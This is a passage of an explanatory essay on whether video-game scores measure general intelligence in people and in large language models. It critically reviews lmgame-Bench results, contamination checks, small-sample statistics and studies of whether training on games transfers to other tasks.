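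Kokkinakis and colleagues had no intelligence scores for players of Dota 2, a similar game, so they looked at age. Ratings in both games peaked among players aged 22 to 27, roughly when raw scores on reasoning tests peak. In two shooting games, players under 22 did about as well as those aged 22 to 27. This is very indirect evidence, because many other things change between the ages of 15 and 30, and the Dota 2 data covered only 286 players. Quiroga and colleagues cite another study in which Dota 2 skill correlated with memory tests at only 0.03 to 0.24.

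Differences in practice may not stop games from measuring intelligence. The forum post *video games > IQ tests* argues that a good combination of games measures intelligence better than IQ tests do, because games pose bigger problems that use more of the mind. One objection in the discussion is that people whose parents banned video games do badly at new ones, however clever they are. But among more than 17,000 League of Legends players with a settled rank, the number of games played correlated with rating at only 0.02. In a 1989 study of the arcade-style game Space Fortress, the correlation between game scores and an intelligence test rose with practice, from 0.28 to 0.68. Presumably the early scores depended on what people had played before, and the later ones on how well they learned.

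Quiroga and colleagues think that practice does not make a game a worse test of intelligence if the game is moderately complex, its levels differ from one another, and no trick learned on one level solves the next.

### Why the human result may not apply to machines

In 1986, psychologists compared people's scores on several Atari games, including Breakout, with their scores on intelligence tests and found correlations from 0.18 to 0.50. DeepMind's 2015 network played Breakout far better than a professional games tester, but this doesn't show that the network was intelligent, since it couldn't read the questions on an intelligence test.

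Game scores correlate with other abilities among people because people have the same kind of brain and differ in how well it works, so someone who is good at one mental task tends to be good at others. Remembering a long string of digits is a sign of good reasoning in a person, but a phone can store millions of digits and can't reason. People also have roughly similar amounts of practice, whereas OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2. Studies of League of Legends players therefore can't show whether a score predicts other abilities after that much training.

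Large language models are more like people in this respect. Developers build these models in much the same way as one another, and a model that is better at one task tends to be better at most others. Their game scores might therefore predict their scores on other tasks, at least until a developer trains one on the games.

### Six games and thirteen models

Hu and colleagues tested this with lmgame-Bench. Four of its six games take place on a grid: Sokoban, Tetris, 2048 (merging numbered tiles) and Candy Crush (lining up matching candies). The others are Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney, in which the player is a defense lawyer who looks for contradictions in testimony. The 13 models they tested came out in 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

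Without help, 40% of runs by models that accept images did no better than random play. With a harness that described the scene in text and kept notes on earlier moves, 86.7% of runs beat random play. The table shows raw game scores with the harness for six of the models. Most of the o1 and o3 scores come from a single run.

| Model | Sokoban | Mario | Tetris | 2048 | Candy Crush | Ace Attorney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
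| o3 | 8.0 | 3,445 | 42 | 128 | 647 | 16 |
| o1 | 2.3 | 855 | 35 | 129 | 159 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3 | 1,498 | 23 | 117 | 416 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.3 | 1,419 | 16 | 113 | 484 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 2,047 | 14 | 107 | 147 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 1,469 | 10 | 106 | 129 | 0 |
| Random play | 0 | 987 | 10 | 100 | 117 | 0 |

The models' order is fairly consistent except in Super Mario Bros., where o1 did worse than random play and GPT-4o beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores in that game also varied widely between runs of the same model.

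All six games are famous, so the researchers checked for contamination. They consider it negligible in the four grid games, which have too many possible positions to memorise. For Super Mario Bros., they shuffled ten frames from the first level and asked models to put them in order. The best model placed about 31% of the frames correctly, compared with 9% for guessing, and accuracy on this task did not significantly predict game performance.

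For Ace Attorney, the researchers asked models to write out the evidence and cross-examinations of the first two cases from memory. Across six models, the similarity between this text and the real script had a correlation of 0.87 with the game score. The correlation fell to 0.62 after the researchers replaced names with labels such as "Lawyer 1", reworded the story, and told the models to forget the game and explain their reasoning.

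Because 0.62 is not statistically significant, Hu and colleagues conclude that the correlation disappeared. But with only six models, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant, so 0.62 is quite compatible with memory still playing a large part. In their conference slides, they more carefully describe the change as a reduction in memorisation.

To find out what the games measure, the researchers compared eight of the models on the games and on 20 other benchmarks. They also tried to predict each game's ranking of the models from five kinds of benchmark: language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The last column shows how well the predicted rankings correlated with the real ones.

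| Game | Closest benchmarks | Prediction from five kinds of benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Mathematics and coding | 0.93 |
| Candy Crush | Coding | 0.86 |
| Ace Attorney | Language | 0.85 |
| Tetris | Pattern and word puzzles | 0.83 |
| Super Mario Bros. | None clearly | 0.30 |
| 2048 | Pattern and word puzzles | 0.25 |

These pairings make sense because Sokoban, like a proof, requires working out a long sequence of steps in which one mistake can ruin the whole attempt, and Ace Attorney is mostly reading. Scores on Super Mario Bros., the game closest to Togelius's idea of a video game, predicted almost nothing.

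### How eight models can mislead

The high numbers in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. In an ordinary regression, five columns of random numbers would explain on average 5/7 of the variation among eight models, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. Hu and colleagues allowed only positive weights, which makes high correlations by chance less likely, but eight models are still far too few to estimate five weights.

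The simple correlations have a different problem, which the link between Sokoban and mathematics illustrates. The next table compares the eight models' Sokoban scores with their ranks on MATH 500, a set of competition problems. (As printed, the paper's ranks put GPT-4o first and o3 seventh. They make sense if the columns follow the order in which the paper lists the models elsewhere, which this table assumes.)

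| Model | Reasoning model? | Sokoban score | MATH 500 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 4.3 | 1 |
| o3 | Yes | 8.0 | 2 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 5.3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 2.3 | 4 |
| o1 | Yes | 2.3 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 0 | 8 |

The two rankings correlate at 0.90, but much of that correlation comes from the three models that don't reason at length before answering, which came last on both. Among the five reasoning models, the correlation is 0.67, which could easily be chance. So the table shows that reasoning at length helps with both Sokoban and mathematics, but it is little evidence that a Sokoban score can distinguish two similar models, as a researcher choosing between them would want.

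Progress over time has the same effect. Newer models score higher on nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample mixes old and new models. Suppose game scores G and mathematics scores M each correlate at 0.9 with release date T. Even if they had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the observed correlation is 0.90, the part that release date doesn't explain is

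$$\frac{r_{GM} - r_{GT}\,r_{MT}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GT}^2)(1-r_{MT}^2)}} = \frac{0.90-0.81}{0.19} \approx 0.47$$

A better study would use perhaps 30 models of about the same age, which would make a correlation of 0.36 statistically significant. It would also compare games with tests of single abilities. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, by Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, does this with word games such as Taboo and tests of abilities such as working memory. If scores on a game correlated with working memory among otherwise similar models, they would be much easier to interpret than scores that correlated with another broad benchmark.

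### Does training on games improve anything else?

If a game exercises a general skill, training on it might improve performance on other tasks that need the same skill. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on two simple games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board, and the model earned a reward for naming the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, the model had to say whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The researchers compared the game-trained model with MM-Eureka, a version of the same model that other researchers had trained on mathematics.

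| Test | Before training | After the two games | MM-Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7% | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| Geometry | 44.8% | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Counting and arithmetic with pictured blocks | 54.9% | 81.7% | 79.3% |
| College-level questions in six fields | 45.7% | 47.7% | 46.4% |

Training on games greatly improved the model's score with pictured blocks, but training on mathematics improved it nearly as much. The model may therefore have learned to reason more carefully before answering, which either kind of training would encourage. The geometry comparison is also less impressive than it looks. MM-Eureka scored 53.1% on one geometry test but 3.8% on the other, where the untrained model scored 45.6%. The 3.8% seems more likely to come from answers in the wrong format than from lost knowledge of geometry.

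The control experiments used only Snake. Rewarding random moves barely changed the model's average score across mathematics, geometry and the block problems, which went from 49.1% before training to 49.4%. Teaching the model to imitate correct answers lowered the average to 47.2%, while rewarding correct moves raised it to 62.3%. So the improvement depended on both the content of the game and learning by trial and error.

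But the game prompts also contained advice written by GPT-4o, such as to calculate the distance to the nearest apple. The mathematics score rose from 47.7% to 49.4% with this advice but only to 48.0% without it, so most of the small gain depended on mathematical hints.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by having them play text games against copies of themselves. The games were tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, in which two players each get one of three cards. After this training, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight reasoning benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same base model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model instead raised its average to 39.7%.

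A base model such as this one has learned to continue text but has had little training in answering questions, so almost any practice at reasoning towards an answer might help. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had such training, gained only 2 points. Hu and colleagues also point out that another model in the study scored much lower before training than its developer had published. If those starting scores were too low, that model's improvement would look larger than it was.

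Hu and colleagues found much less transfer when they trained a similar small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a simplified Sokoban. The first test below involves stacking blocks in the right order, and the fourth simulates an online shop.

| Test | Before | After training on Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks, shown as a grid | 9.0% | 29.5% |
| Stacking blocks, described in sentences | 64.7% | 64.1% |
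| School mathematics | 89.5% | 89.0% |
| Online shopping | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| Writing database queries | 25.0% | 17.5% |

The transfer was narrow, since the model improved at stacking blocks when they looked like a Sokoban board but not when sentences described the same task. The shopping result also depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers stopped asking the untrained model to write out its thoughts first, its score rose to 37.9%, a far bigger gain than training on Sokoban produced.

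Games may also help to train robots. *D2E* (2025) describes a model that first learned from 1,300 hours of desktop recordings, including videos for which software had inferred the key presses and mouse movements. It later succeeded in 96.6% of trials on LIBERO, which tests handling objects, and 83.3% on CANVAS, which tests navigation. It is plausible that the desktop training helped, since players and robots both have to turn images into movements. But measuring how much it helped would require comparing these scores with those of an identical model that had skipped it.

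### A good exercise can be a bad test

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, Kuhn poker alone raised the average by 9.4 points, from 34.0% to 43.4%, while all three games together raised it by 10.5 points. Yet Kuhn poker would be a useless test of intelligence, because a program of a few lines can play it perfectly.

Training a model on a game also makes the game an unreliable test of the model's general ability. After its training, the small model of Xie and colleagues beat GPT-4o in eight of ten matches of Snake, but it scored 47.7% on the college-level questions, while GPT-4o scored 60.5%. Training on Snake and Rotation didn't reliably help the small model in other video games. Its score doubled in Ms. Pac-Man but fell from 9 to 0 in Breakout.

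### Good at proofs, bad at puzzles

A game score can also greatly underestimate what a model can do outside games. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored very low on ARC-AGI-3, although it had already solved open problems in mathematics.

One explanation is that models lack a general ability that the games require. Togelius, for example, attributes models' success at programming to heavy practice. Models have not practised unfamiliar games, so these games test whether a model can explore, notice that its plan is failing and try something else. The first results on Earthborne Rangers support this explanation, since neither poor vision nor slow reactions can account for them.

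The alternative is that games require skills that proofs and programs don't, such as reading pictures and timing button presses. In Sokoban, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.0 from pictures and 6.0 when it also received the board as text. Adding a record of past moves made no difference, so most of its trouble was in reading the picture. In Super Mario Bros., Hu and colleagues found that models correctly chose to jump over a pipe but then failed to choose how long to hold the button. The models received a picture only after each action had ended, so it didn't show how high Mario had jumped.

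Each explanation was right about some of the 2025 models. The text description raised Gemini's score in Sokoban, but GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored zero with it. Those three were also the weakest of the eight models at mathematics, so their Sokoban scores reflected a weakness that mattered outside the game.

For the newest models, the second explanation fits better. They score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3, at least with software that preserves their reasoning, and they now learn from practice at Earthborne Rangers. The largest remaining gap is in live play, where GPT-6 Astra fails most of the small games it can solve when they pause for it.

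Driving a car and holding a conversation require quick responses, but speed doesn't help with a mathematical proof. A low score in a real-time game is therefore a good reason to doubt that a model could drive or hold a conversation, but it is weak evidence against the model's mathematical ability.
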